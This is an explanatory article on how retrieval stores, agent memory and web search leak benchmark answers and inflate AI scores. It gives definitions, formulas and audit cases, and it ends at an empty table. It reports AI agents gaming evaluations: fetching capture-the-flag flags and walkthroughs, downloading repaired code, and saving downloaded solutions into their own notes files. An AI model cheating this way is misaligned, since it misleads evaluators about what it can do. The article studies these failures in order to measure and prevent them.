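# Answer-leakage filters in retrieval and the validity of benchmark scores

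## Retrieval, stored memory and benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, count how many it gets right, and treat the count as a measure of some ability, such as mathematical reasoning. Many current systems use retrieval, which means they search solved problems, notes from their own past work, documents or web pages, and read the best matches before they answer. Retrieval often improves the answers, but the searched material may contain the answer to a test question. A system can then copy that answer and score the point without having the ability the question is meant to measure. One defence is an answer filter, a rule that hides stored items in which the expected answer appears. With such a filter in place, the meaning of a score depends on how the benchmark counts answers and how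 retrieval works.

### What the score counts

A benchmark is made up of items, each a single question or problem. One item in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, gives the identity sin⁷x = a sin 7x + b sin 5x + c sin 3x + d sin x, true for every angle x, and asks for d. Each item comes with a gold answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. Here it is 35/64. A short program can mark the system's reply by extracting the final answer, tidying the formatting and checking whether it matches the gold answer. Where a right answer can take many forms, researchers often ask a second AI model to judge. Coding benchmarks usually run the submitted program against a set of tests, so there may be many acceptable answers and no single gold one.

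Accuracy is the share of items that the system gets right. Each item counts for more on a smaller benchmark. One answer changes the score by 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 3.3 on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Evaluators often run the system several times on each item and average the results. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses "trial" to mean one such attempt.

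*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the much larger population of similar questions from which they could have come. Most readers care about generalized accuracy. A copied answer counts in full towards benchmark accuracy but gives no information about generalized accuracy, because the next question of the same type may have no stored answer to copy.

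### How retrieval works, step by step

These systems run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. What a model learns is stored in its parameters, numbers that normally stay fixed after training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a language model with a searchable copy of Wikipedia and gave the combination its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation. Part of the appeal was that anyone could update the information available to the system by replacing the Wikipedia copy, without retraining the model.

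Below, x is a question and y is its gold answer. The store, M, is everything the system can retrieve from at test time, and each retrievable item in it is an entry. R(x) is the set of entries the system retrieves for x, and ŷ is the system's final answer, which counts as correct when it matches y.

Before the system receives any questions, developers split the material into entries of manageable length (Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each). An encoder, usually a small neural network, then converts each entry into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.

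When x comes in, the system turns it into a query. In the simplest case the query is the question itself, and the same encoder gives it a vector q. The system then compares q with the vector e of each entry. The usual measure, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out along with the rest of the procedure, is cosine similarity:

sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The system ranks the entries by this score and keeps the best k:

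R(x) = the k entries of M with the highest sim(q, e)

It pastes the question and the text of those entries into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes. The model then produces ŷ from the question and the entries.

*ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) gave small reasoning models access to a store of solved mathematics problems. For the sin⁷x question above, the first entry retrieved was a problem in which the solver must write cos⁷θ as a sum of terms b₁cos θ, b₂cos 2θ and so on up to b₇cos 7θ, and then add up the squares of the coefficients. The final answer is different, but the method for breaking up the seventh power is the same, and a model given the worked solution has a good chance of applying that method.

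R(x) is tiny compared with M. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each question, they passed the model three chunks of at most 256 words each, with the best match placed closest to the question. So an answer in M does harm only when the ranking brings it into R(x).

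Many systems depart from this outline, sometimes in ways that change what R(x) can contain. An AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions on its own, can read its first results, write a new query and search again. R(x) is then everything its searches returned during the run. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents received five results per search. OpenAI's GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question with the stronger of two search tools, for a total of roughly 110 results, some of them perhaps repeats. Ranking also doesn't have to use vectors. Older methods match keywords, and in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) agents searched a document collection with ordinary command-line tools and no index.

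Singh and colleagues changed the query to include a provisional answer as well as the question. Their system gets this answer by pausing the model partway through its reasoning and asking for one. The stored vectors also cover each problem along with its solution, so similarity between answers, as well as between questions, can affect the ranking.

### Four kinds of store

*ThinkRetrieve* retrieves from a bank of solved problems. For the mathematics benchmarks, the bank holds 309,609 synthetic problems with step-by-step solutions, taken from a public collection. For SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Singh and colleagues used the benchmark's own training questions. These banks are meant to show the model how to solve a type of problem, and nearly every entry ends with an answer.

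Other systems build their own store as they work. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) started an agent with an empty memory and gave it a series of tasks, such as finding something on a website or fixing a software fault. After each task, a language model judged whether the attempt had succeeded, without seeing the gold answer. The system then distilled the attempt, whether judged a success or a failure, into short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice. On the next task, it retrieved the most similar past experiences and added their notes to the agent's instructions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the success rate on a web-browsing benchmark from 40.5% to 48.8%. *REM* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. It turns each finished run into a document describing how the agent located, understood and fixed the fault and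 checked the fix, then places the best-matching document at the start of a new run. Because this kind of store grows during the test, R(x) for the same question can change depending on where the question falls in the sequence.

A fixed document collection stays the same for every question and every system, which makes comparisons fair and lets other researchers repeat them. The one in *BrowseComp-Plus* has 100,195 web documents for 830 hard research questions. Human annotators marked the documents that contain the final answer, an average of 2.9 per question. The designers want the agent to find one of these documents, since that is the skill under test. The collection also includes many plausible distractors. Collections vary widely in size, and *CORE* (2026), a study of research agents, used the *BrowseComp-Plus* collection, one of about 6 million Wikipedia articles, and one of 553 million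 web documents.

The last kind is the open web, which an agent reaches through a live search engine. BrowseComp, the benchmark from which Chen and colleagues drew their questions, uses the open web this way and has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find. Nobody can list what M contains here. As Chen and colleagues point out, the pages change over time and the search service is a black box, so two runs of the same test a month apart may draw on different stores. Web pages can also reproduce the benchmark's questions and answers, and researchers call it search-time contamination when an agent retrieves them during a test.

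### Training contamination, and why cleaning does not reach the store

The better-known way for a test answer to reach a system is training contamination, in which the model learns from data that contains test questions or answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: web crawls that collect the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems, later rounds of training on similar questions and answers, and developers who add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Paraphrased and translated items count too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave models a few solved examples and one question, let them keep writing after the answer, and checked whether they recited other test items. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark,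 and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, including the reference answers, although none of those items were in its input. When the researchers gave no credit for recited items, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models they tested. That correction is severe, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items anyway.

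The standard remedy is to search the training data for test items and delete them before training. Suppose a developer does this perfectly, so that nothing about x or y influenced the parameters. If the system searches M when the model is tested on x, and M holds a copy of x with its answer, then y is added to the model's context before it replies. Deleting test items from the training data doesn't prevent this, because the answer comes from M rather than the parameters. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) makes the same distinction between contamination before an evaluation and contamination during it.

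A stray copy of a question can do more harm in a retrieval store than in training data. One page among billions may have little effect on a model's parameters, but a retriever ranks text by its similarity to the question. An entry that repeats the question x will therefore usually score close to the maximum of 1 and go to the top of the ranking, however large the store is.

In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) introduced RETRO, a model that could search its own training data during a test. They warned that such models might exploit leaked test material more easily than others. They removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, and because the training data and the retrieval store came from the same source, one cleaning could serve both. This is mostly no longer possible, because a company now trains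 the model and someone else may attach a store to it much later, let it write one, or connect it to the web.

Models use matching text in retrieved passages. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) measured how well a RETRO model predicted each next token. When the five preceding tokens also appeared in a retrieved passage, the model's prediction error was only 6% of its error on tokens with no such overlap. The paper attributes this to the model switching into a "copy mode". The result shows that a matching passage can strongly affect a model's predictions, though RETRO was built to predict text and a modern agent may behave differently.

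### When the retrieved set contains the answer

A system can answer an item correctly without retrieving a stored answer. In one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the right answer, using what its parameters held or partial clues in the documents. A system can also learn a method from a worked example and apply it to new numbers, as Singh and colleagues hoped. Or it can find the answer in the retrieved text and repeat it. Shao and colleagues note that on simple factual questions, once the right passage is in the context, the model "only needs to extract the answer". *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) is harsher about retrieved content that holds both the test question and its answer, describing the reasoning as collapsing into looking up a value under its key.

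Retrieved text can contain the gold answer y even if its own final answer is different. The cos⁷θ problem from earlier ends in 429/1024, but its first coefficient, b₁, is 35/64, which is the gold answer to the sin⁷x question. A solution that computes the coefficients one by one therefore includes that answer as an intermediate step. A model given this solution could copy the number, or it could learn the method and derive the number itself, and ŷ would be the same either way. If R(x) contains y, a correct answer may be a copy, which still counts as correct when accuracy is computed.

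## When a retrieved answer is leakage and when it is evidence

Copying an answer from a retrieved entry is a fault in some tests and the desired behaviour in others. An agent on *BrowseComp-Plus* is meant to find a document containing the answer and repeat it, but a model on MATH-500 is not meant to find the test problem with its solution and repeat the last line. In both cases the retrieved text contains the correct answer and the model's output matches it, so leakage cannot be defined by the match alone.

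Data mining researchers faced this problem before language models existed. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the thing a model has to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". This definition depends mostly on the word "legitimately", which the paper ties to goals that the researcher has to state. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) gives two easy cases: the target itself among the inputs, and information from the future in a prediction task. Other cases depend on the task. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) points out that the background of a photograph can be a spurious shortcut in one classification task and relevant evidence in another, such as telling day from night.

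*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) restates the older definition in terms of what is legitimately available at prediction time. A system with retrieval makes its predictions during the test, when everything in M is available to it. Whether M is *legitimately* available depends on what the test is for.

### Three definitions

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use the term search-time contamination in a formal definition. Under this definition, an entry counts as contamination if it hints at the answer because it derives from the benchmark. Examples include a copy of the benchmark on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face and a blog post that quotes a test question and works through it. The paper's abstract is narrower and covers only sources that contain the test question, "or a near-duplicate", together with its answer.

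An auditor sees the text of an entry and usually can't see its history. Dammu (2026), in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, therefore compares wording. In the stricter of two versions, an entry e counts as contamination for question x when

f(x, e) ≥ τ and e contains y

where f measures how much of the question's wording turns up in the entry and τ is a threshold. This is a reasonable stand-in for origin, but it can go wrong. One of Dammu's examples of contamination is the question "What was the shortest war in history?", whose gold answer is the Anglo-Zanzibar War. The offending page is the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article on that war. Nothing suggests that the article derives from the benchmark; the two simply deal with the same fact. Dammu presents this page as a case of training contamination, but the audit of web search results has the same difficulty. English Wikipedia supplied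 498 of the flagged documents there, and some of those are the articles from which annotators had written the questions.

Answer filters define leakage by content. An entry e is leakage for a test item x if e contains the answer y. This definition is practical because a program can check it without knowing where the entry came from or what the benchmark is for.

The definition by purpose is closest to the data mining one. Under this definition, e is leakage if it gives away y and so lets the system bypass the ability that the benchmark's designers want to measure. Hamin and Edelman define cheating similarly in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between the intended measurement and the task as built, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". Validity is the degree to which evidence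 supports the interpretation placed on a score. They call it solution contamination when the model cheats by reaching information that improperly reveals the solution.

One way to apply the purpose definition is to imagine a system that lacks the ability being tested. The retrieved answer e is leakage if that system could still use it to get from x to y, and evidence if doing so requires the ability. The drawback is that someone has to specify the ability, and benchmark designers are often vague about it.

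The definitions give different verdicts on quite ordinary cases:

| Question and retrieved entry | Leakage by origin? | Leakage by content? | Leakage by purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question; encyclopedia page with the answer | No | Yes | Only if the test is of what the model already knows |
| Question about a past conversation; the stored conversation | No, if "evaluation set" means the questions and answer key | Yes, where the answer appears in it | No |
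| Maths problem; solved twin with new numbers and a new answer | Only if someone made the twin from the test item | Usually not | Depends on how much of the work the test is about |
| Maths problem; unrelated problem that also ends in 6 | No | Yes | No |
| Software bug; the public fix | No | No single answer to match | Yes, if the test is of debugging |

### Grades of search-time contamination

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* keeps the idea of contamination but splits it into three grades of increasing severity:

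- **Benchmark metadata leakage**: the search results include web addresses that expose the name of a benchmark or the identifiers of its questions. The agent has not opened the pages yet.
- **Question-context leakage**: the agent retrieves the exact wording of the question, or very specific text surrounding it, without the gold answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage**: the agent retrieves content that holds both the question and its gold answer.

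Explicit answer leakage is the grade the three definitions mostly agree on, at least when the benchmark is meant to test reasoning. A web address with a benchmark's name in it contains no clue to any particular answer, so it isn't contamination under Han and colleagues' formal definition. It is more a sign that the agent has come close to the benchmark's files.

Question context is the grade that is hard to classify. The paper's example is the original article from which somebody built the test question. The article isn't leakage under the origin definition, because the benchmark derives from the article and not the reverse. But the article may narrow the search so far that little reasoning remains.

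PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no and maybe, shows how hard it can be to tell evidence from leakage. Its designers built it from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and the standard task supplies the relevant abstract as context. When a research agent called Valyu searched PubMed, the same study found contamination on most of a sample of 100 questions. But the test-taker is supposed to interpret the results in the abstract, and still has to do so after finding them. If the retrieved copy also states the paper's conclusion, little is left to interpret, so the same page can contain both evidence and leakage.

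### Tests in which the store must hold the answer

Open-domain question answering is the clearest example. A system has to answer a factual question, such as "Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born?", from a large collection of documents. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which the answer is always a stretch of text from one of the passages, so a question can't be answered if no passage contains the answer. Under the content definition, every passage that could support a correct answer is therefore leakage.

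Karpukhin and colleagues in fact trained their retriever, DPR, to look for those passages. For three of their five datasets they had only questions and answers, with no record of which passage supported which answer. They ran BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and took the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer string as the relevant one. If none of the top 100 passages contained it, they threw the question out. For contrast they added "hard negatives", passages that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer string. Training then minimised

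L = −log [ exp(sim(x, p⁺)) / ( exp(sim(x, p⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(x, pⱼ⁻)) ) ]

where p⁺ is the relevant passage, the pⱼ⁻ are the irrelevant ones, and sim is the plain dot product of the two vectors. The loss falls when the question's vector moves towards the relevant passage and away from the others. DPR therefore learned to place questions near text that contains their answers.

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, training a retriever on passages selected by the answer string instead of by human annotators lowered retrieval accuracy by only about one percentage point. Adding one hard negative per question raised the share of questions with an answer among the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%. That measure also depends on finding the answer in the retrieved text. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) defines a passage as relevant if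 it contains the answer's sequence of tokens. An answer filter with the same matching rule would hide every relevant passage and reduce any retriever's accuracy to zero.

The same encyclopedia page is evidence in a test of whether a system can find and read a source, but leakage in a test of what the model remembers, because a model that remembers nothing could get the answer from the page. Han and colleagues point out that a model can answer SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from existing knowledge alone, and that capability benchmarks like it were not designed to test web search. Among the reasons they give is that these benchmarks don't measure how well an agent searches or uses what it finds.

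This is hard to reconcile with their own definition. An ordinary encyclopedia page does not derive from SimpleQA, so an audit based on origin would not count it as leakage, yet it removes the need for the model to remember the answer as completely as a copy of the answer key would. A SimpleQA score could therefore pass such an audit even if it mostly reflects search.

Tests of conversation memory also need the answer in the store. *LongMemEval* (2024) asks questions about a user's earlier chats with an assistant. In the edition that *HeadMem* (2026) uses, each of the 500 questions has its own history of about 48 chat sessions, and the benchmark marks the turns that hold the evidence with the label "has_answer". *HeadMem* measures how many of those turns a retrieval method selects. *Beyond Recall* (2026) observes that every answer is a fact somebody literally said in the conversation. However,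 most questions need evidence from several sessions, sometimes as many as six, so finding one relevant turn often isn't enough.

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) used a similar benchmark, LoCoMo. They gave a language model the question, the gold answer and a retrieved entry, and asked whether the entry could directly help produce the correct answer. Across nine combinations of storage and retrieval methods, the share of entries that passed this check had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. This is a good result for a memory test, but on a mathematics benchmark meant to test whether a model can work answers out, it would be a reason to examine the store very closely.

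The origin definition only makes sense here if "evaluation set" means the questions and the answer key. The chat histories are also part of the benchmark, so on a literal reading everything in the store derives from the evaluation set.

Memory tests can still leak. Suppose Alice mentions in a stored chat that she adopted a dog in March, and a test question asks when she adopted it. The chat is evidence. But if the assistant took the same test last week and saved a note with the question and the marked answer, "March", retrieving that note is leakage, because the system no longer has to find the fact in the conversation. Both entries contain "March", so the content definition classifies them the same way.

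### Entries that share a method, or only a number

Suppose a test question asks how many positive divisors 360 has. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, adding one to each exponent and multiplying gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Suppose also that the store holds two near-duplicates with worked solutions. One asks about 504, which is 2³ × 3² × 7 and also has 24 divisors. The other asks about 720, which is 2⁴ × 3² × 5 and has 30. Judged by content, only the solution for 504 is leakage. But a model could follow either solution line by line and arrive at 24.

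Published rules disagree on such near-duplicate questions. Han and colleagues, in their abstract, count a near-duplicate with its answer as contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* instead instructs its judging model to treat a similar question with different numbers, a different patient or different lab values as legitimate knowledge. This is somewhat reasonable for medical questions, which that study is about, because a new age or lab value can change the diagnosis, and a system that copies the old answer will then be wrong. That reason is weaker when a change, such as 360 to 720, leaves the method the same.

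Judged by purpose, whether a retrieved solution counts as leakage depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. If it tests whether a model can devise a method for an unfamiliar problem, the solution for 720 supplies most of what is being tested and leaves some factorising and arithmetic. If it tests whether a model can learn from worked examples, the model ought to use that solution. Retrieved material also varies in how much it reveals. An exact copy reveals everything, the same problem with new numbers reveals the method, and the cos⁷θ problem from *ThinkRetrieve* reveals a technique that the model still has to adapt. A textbook chapter on trigonometric identities reveals even less. No obvious point on this scale separates help from leakage, so researchers have to choose one and report their choice.

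A stored question about bus timetables may have the same answer, 6, as an unrelated test question about triangles. Under the content definition, the bus problem is a leak, even though a model that copied its answer would be right only by luck.

How much a match means depends on how often the answer turns up by chance. Let r be the share of entries in the store that really do leak, and c the chance that an innocent entry contains y. If every real leak contains y, Bayes' rule gives

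P(leak | entry contains y) = r / (r + (1 − r)c)

Suppose one entry in 100,000 leaks the answer. If the answer is 6 and 1% of the other entries contain a 6, only about one match in a thousand is a leak. If the answer is a long random string with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any other entry, practically every match is a leak.

Finding a test's answer on a retrieved page is stronger evidence of leakage when the answer is unlikely to appear there by chance. In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to break into a practice computer system and bring back a secret string, the flag. Hamin and Edelman found that agents working on Cybench, a benchmark of these challenges, searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs. A page with the right flag on it was almost certainly written by someone who knew the solution. In PubMedQA, the answer may be just "yes", so finding it on a page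 is almost no evidence of leakage.

### Answers that appear only later

SWE-bench Verified asks coding agents to fix real bugs from open-source projects. The agent starts from the code before the repair, but the project's maintainers have already published their fix. Hamin and Edelman found agents that looked up newer versions of the code on GitHub or installed them with a package manager, and they class this as solution contamination.

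Downloading the repaired code is a leak because the benchmark is meant to test debugging, and the download involves none. Neither the origin nor the content of the code is enough to classify it as a leak, since the fix existed before the benchmark derived from it and there is no single gold answer to search for. In ordinary work the same lookup would be sensible, and a programmer who discovers that a newer release fixes the bug should usually just upgrade.

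Fact-checking researchers ran into this problem some years earlier and called it leaked evidence. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) asked whether automated systems that retrieve documents related to a claim and predict a verdict from them could refute new false claims. One example is the claim that producing the COVID-19 vaccine could kill 500,000 sharks. Nobody had published a document saying that this would not happen. Professional fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines use squalene, which is harvested from sharks. Once they published their report, a search for the claim could return its refutation, but a system checking a new claim will have no such report to find. Glockner and colleagues therefore require that evidence "must not contain information that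 only existed after the claim was verified".

None of the ten datasets of real-world misinformation that they surveyed met that standard while also supplying enough evidence to justify a verdict. They looked most closely at MultiFC, which pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with snippets from Google searches. Using web addresses and telltale phrases, they found leaked evidence for 69.7% of its 16,244 misinformation claims. When they read through 100 claims that this method had passed as clean, they found leaked evidence for 32 of them.

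Excluding the fact-checkers' websites would not have solved the problem, because other people repeat their verdicts. One Pinterest snippet credits "Fake news reports" with the story that the singer Merle Haggard left his estate to an LGBT group. A filter for the verdict label "false" would not remove it.

Glockner and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict verdicts from the snippets alone, without the claims. On claims from the website PolitiFact, its micro-averaged F1 (equivalent to accuracy here) was 59.2% where they had detected leaked evidence and 23.0% where they had not. The two groups differ in their mix of verdicts, so part of the gap may not be due to leakage. But the model also scored higher with leaked snippets than with unleaked ones when they tested both on the same claims. A model that hasn't seen a claim can't be checking it, so the higher score is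 little evidence of fact-checking ability.

Another task in the same field is to recognise when a new post repeats a claim that fact-checkers have already checked. In that task, the system should find the fact-checkers' report.

Glockner and colleagues' rule applies the purpose definition by checking whether the information existed when the system is supposed to answer. The same rule would work for SWE-bench Verified, where evaluators could hide all code published after the bug report. It would not filter out a near-identical maths problem that has been in print for decades.

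### Which definition suits which task

Answer leakage is the retrieval of content that gives away the gold answer and so bypasses the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Only this definition, which is based on the benchmark's purpose, explains why leakage is a problem for a score. The origin, content and date of retrieved material can be used to detect leakage, but each is reliable for some tasks and useless for others.

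For open-domain question answering, web research and conversation memory, filters should judge retrieved text by its origin. They should block the questions, the answer key and records of earlier runs, but allow the source documents. Filtering by content doesn't work for these tasks because it removes the evidence along with the leaks. Dammu likewise says that evaluators of agents whose job is to search have to separate legitimate evidence gathering from access to the benchmark's own material.

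In a test of what a model remembers, filtering pages by content suits the purpose better than filtering by origin, because any page that states the answer defeats the test, whoever wrote it. Content filtering is most effective when the answers are distinctive, such as full names, and it works well for capture-the-flag challenges for the same reason. For debugging, and for claims that nobody has checked yet, a cut-off date is better.

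Leakage is harder to distinguish from evidence when a model answers mathematics questions using a store of solved problems. A filter that matches on the answer will catch an exact copy of the test question, and usually a reworded one, since rewording leaves the answer unchanged. It will also catch many harmless entries when the answer is a small number, and it will miss most problems that differ from the test question only in their numbers. Catching those requires comparing questions as well as answers, and deciding beforehand how much of a worked solution the model may reuse.

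## How test answers reach a system's memory and what they add to its score

A rule about what a system may retrieve only works if the code applies it. The first attempt at retrieval on one benchmark of programming problems had a sensible rule against leakage, but a later copy of the system seems to have broken it.

### The USACO case

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, built a benchmark from 307 problems set in past contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). The model reads a problem and writes a program, which counts as correct if it gives the expected output on every hidden test within time and memory limits. Each problem also has an official written analysis and a Python solution that Shi and colleagues checked against the hidden tests, so a model that copied the solution would get full marks.

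They tried retrieval from two stores. One was a textbook with 30 chapters on algorithms. The other was the benchmark itself, used to imitate a contestant who "has seen all other problems in the USACO set except for the current one". For a test problem x the store was

M(x) = all 307 problems with their solutions, minus x

The model first drafted a solution. The system then searched for the draft and the problem description together using BM25, the keyword-matching method that Karpukhin and colleagues also used, and added the one or two best-matching entries to the context. Retrieval raised the share of problems solved from 8.7% to 14.3% for GPT-4 and from 0.6% to 5.5% for GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 also reviewed its failed attempts, it solved 20.2%, the best result in the paper.

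The words "minus x" matter in this design because without them the problem's own entry would rank first.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes HAL, a public leaderboard that runs many models on nine agent benchmarks. For USACO, HAL adopted Shi and colleagues' method as its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a model. Stein and colleagues (2026) found that the "similar problems" the scaffold gave the model were the test problems themselves. For 107 of the 307 problems, the model received full solution code. A bug in the retrieval step probably caused this, and nothing suggests that anyone intended it. If the filter that excludes the test problem had been missing entirely, nearly every problem would be expected to leak its code, so the filter may have failed only in some cases.

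A standard answer filter would not have helped here, since USACO problems have no single gold answer to search for. The scaffold needed to filter by problem identity, as Shi and colleagues had specified. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) uses a stricter version. Its agents can pay for a hint containing a similar solved problem, and the search excludes every problem from the current competition. This adds some protection against leaks between problems in the same contest, but it too depends on the code applying the rule correctly.

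HAL's *USACO* page lists 12 models with the retrieval scaffold, scoring from 26.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its high reasoning setting to 69.7% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 scored 44.95% with this scaffold and 25.41% with HAL's general-purpose one. The 19.5-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of leaked solutions, because the two scaffolds differ in many other ways and legitimate retrieval should also help, as it did for GPT-4.

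Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, gives another reason for caution about gaps between scaffolds. On a HAL benchmark of airline customer service, the general-purpose scaffold trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so only about half of its attempts were graded, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded every attempt, the two scaffolds tied. USACO grades programs differently, so that fault may not apply to it, but a 19.5-point gap between scaffolds still isn't a measurement of leakage.

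GPT-4.1's score of 44.95% corresponds to 138 solved problems. At most 107 of those solutions can have come from leaked code, so the leak added at most 34.9 percentage points. It added less if GPT-4.1 could have solved any of the 107 problems without the leaked code.

HAL's developers had caught a similar leak on the airline benchmark. One scaffold from the benchmark's official repository gave the model a few worked examples in its prompt, and some of those examples were test tasks. The developers found this only after finishing their runs, when they used a language model to search the logs. They then withdrew the scaffold's results. The log analysis they describe covers this benchmark and three others, but not USACO.

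### Notes from earlier attempts

A memory store that grows during use can collect test answers even if the search has no bugs. If a system keeps its notes from one attempt at a task to the next, the second attempt may start with the finished solution.

ForgeCode, an open-source coding agent, is the best-known case. In the banner above its *Benchmarks Don't Matter*, ForgeCode advertises first place, with 81.8%, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. According to Stein and colleagues, ForgeCode's stored notes held answers from earlier attempts. With a clean scaffold, the pass rate was about 71.7%.

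The Terminal-Bench team gives a slightly different account of where the answers came from. ForgeCode's agent starts by writing notes for itself in a file called AGENTS.md. The team found that in several trials the agent downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team rescored those trials to zero. Each account could be true of different trials. The difference matters for anyone designing a defence, because a developer can delete answers left over from old attempts before the test starts, but a solution fetched during a run isn't in the store at that point. In either case, the notes carry the solution into the model's context.

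Terminal-Bench now takes away a trial's point when the model finds a loophole, and removes the whole submission when the submitter tampers with the test. OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock, fell into the second group because its program file contained encrypted solutions. OpenBlock has apologised publicly. Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests folder along with its agent, and said this happened by accident when it moved its code from one setup to another. In both cases the agent's memory held test material, and readers can't tell from a score which kind of case produced it.

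Records of old runs can also contain answers that no agent found. Liu found this in HAL's archive of the airline benchmark. To check an agent's work, the grader replays the correct actions in the same simulated environment the agent used. The environment logs every action in one list, and HAL saved that list as the agent's own work. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of those records, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence.

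Liu worries about people who count actions or train models on these records. The same contamination would affect a memory system like *REM*, which turns finished runs into documents for later retrieval. A team that built its store from this archive would fill it with gold answers while believing it had saved the agents' experience. Deleting the end of each record wouldn't fix this, because some of the grader's actions are in the middle.

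### From leaked questions to points on the score

Suppose a leak affects a share p of the items on a benchmark. Let A_leak be the system's accuracy on those items when it can retrieve the leaked content, and A_clean its accuracy on *the same items* when it can't. Let B be its accuracy on all the other items. The score with the leak open is

S_open = p × A_leak + (1 − p) × B

and with the leak closed it is

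S_closed = p × A_clean + (1 − p) × B

The other items contribute the same amount to both, so they cancel, and what remains is the inflation:

S_open − S_closed = p × (A_leak − A_clean)

This assumes that closing the leak doesn't change results on the unaffected items. The number of leaked questions, which many audits report, isn't enough to work out how much the leak raised a system's score, because a leak adds nothing on questions the system would have answered correctly anyway.

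For ForgeCode, the formula gives a lower limit on p. The score dropped 10.1 points, from 81.8% to 71.7%. If leaked notes account for the whole drop, they must have affected at least 10.1% of the trials, because accuracy on the affected tasks can't rise by more than 100 points. The true share would be higher if the agent could do some of those tasks without help. If the clean scaffold also lacked something useful and legitimate, leakage accounts for less than 10.1 points.

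In the formula, rescoring to zero subtracts p × A_leak from the score. That is too much by p × A_clean, the tasks the agent would have solved on its own. Rescoring to zero is a reasonable penalty and may deter people, but it underestimates the agent's ability.

Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, published the numbers needed to check the formula. They audited five open models that search the web for long stretches and do well on benchmarks such as BrowseComp. They first used text patterns to find searches and page requests aimed at benchmark-related sites, such as addresses containing "browsecomp" or "huggingface". They then used a language model to check whether the returned text closely matched the test question, and counted a run as leaked only if both checks flagged it. The leaks took five forms, including copies of the reference answers and the saved solution traces of earlier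 agents. For the comparison, they blocked known benchmark pages, filtered the search queries and results, and stopped the agents from reading restricted local files.

For the model called Agents-A1, the leaked share was 11.2%. Its accuracy on those questions was 91.6% with the leak open and 46.5% with it closed:

0.112 × (0.916 − 0.465) = 0.0505, or about 5.1 points

The reported drop in its overall score is also 5.1 points, from 63.4% to 58.3%. The table lists all five models. The last column is calculated by solving the first equation above for B.

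| Model | Leaked share, p | Accuracy on leaked questions, leak open | Same questions, leak closed | Inflation by formula (points) | Reported drop (points) | Accuracy on other questions, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
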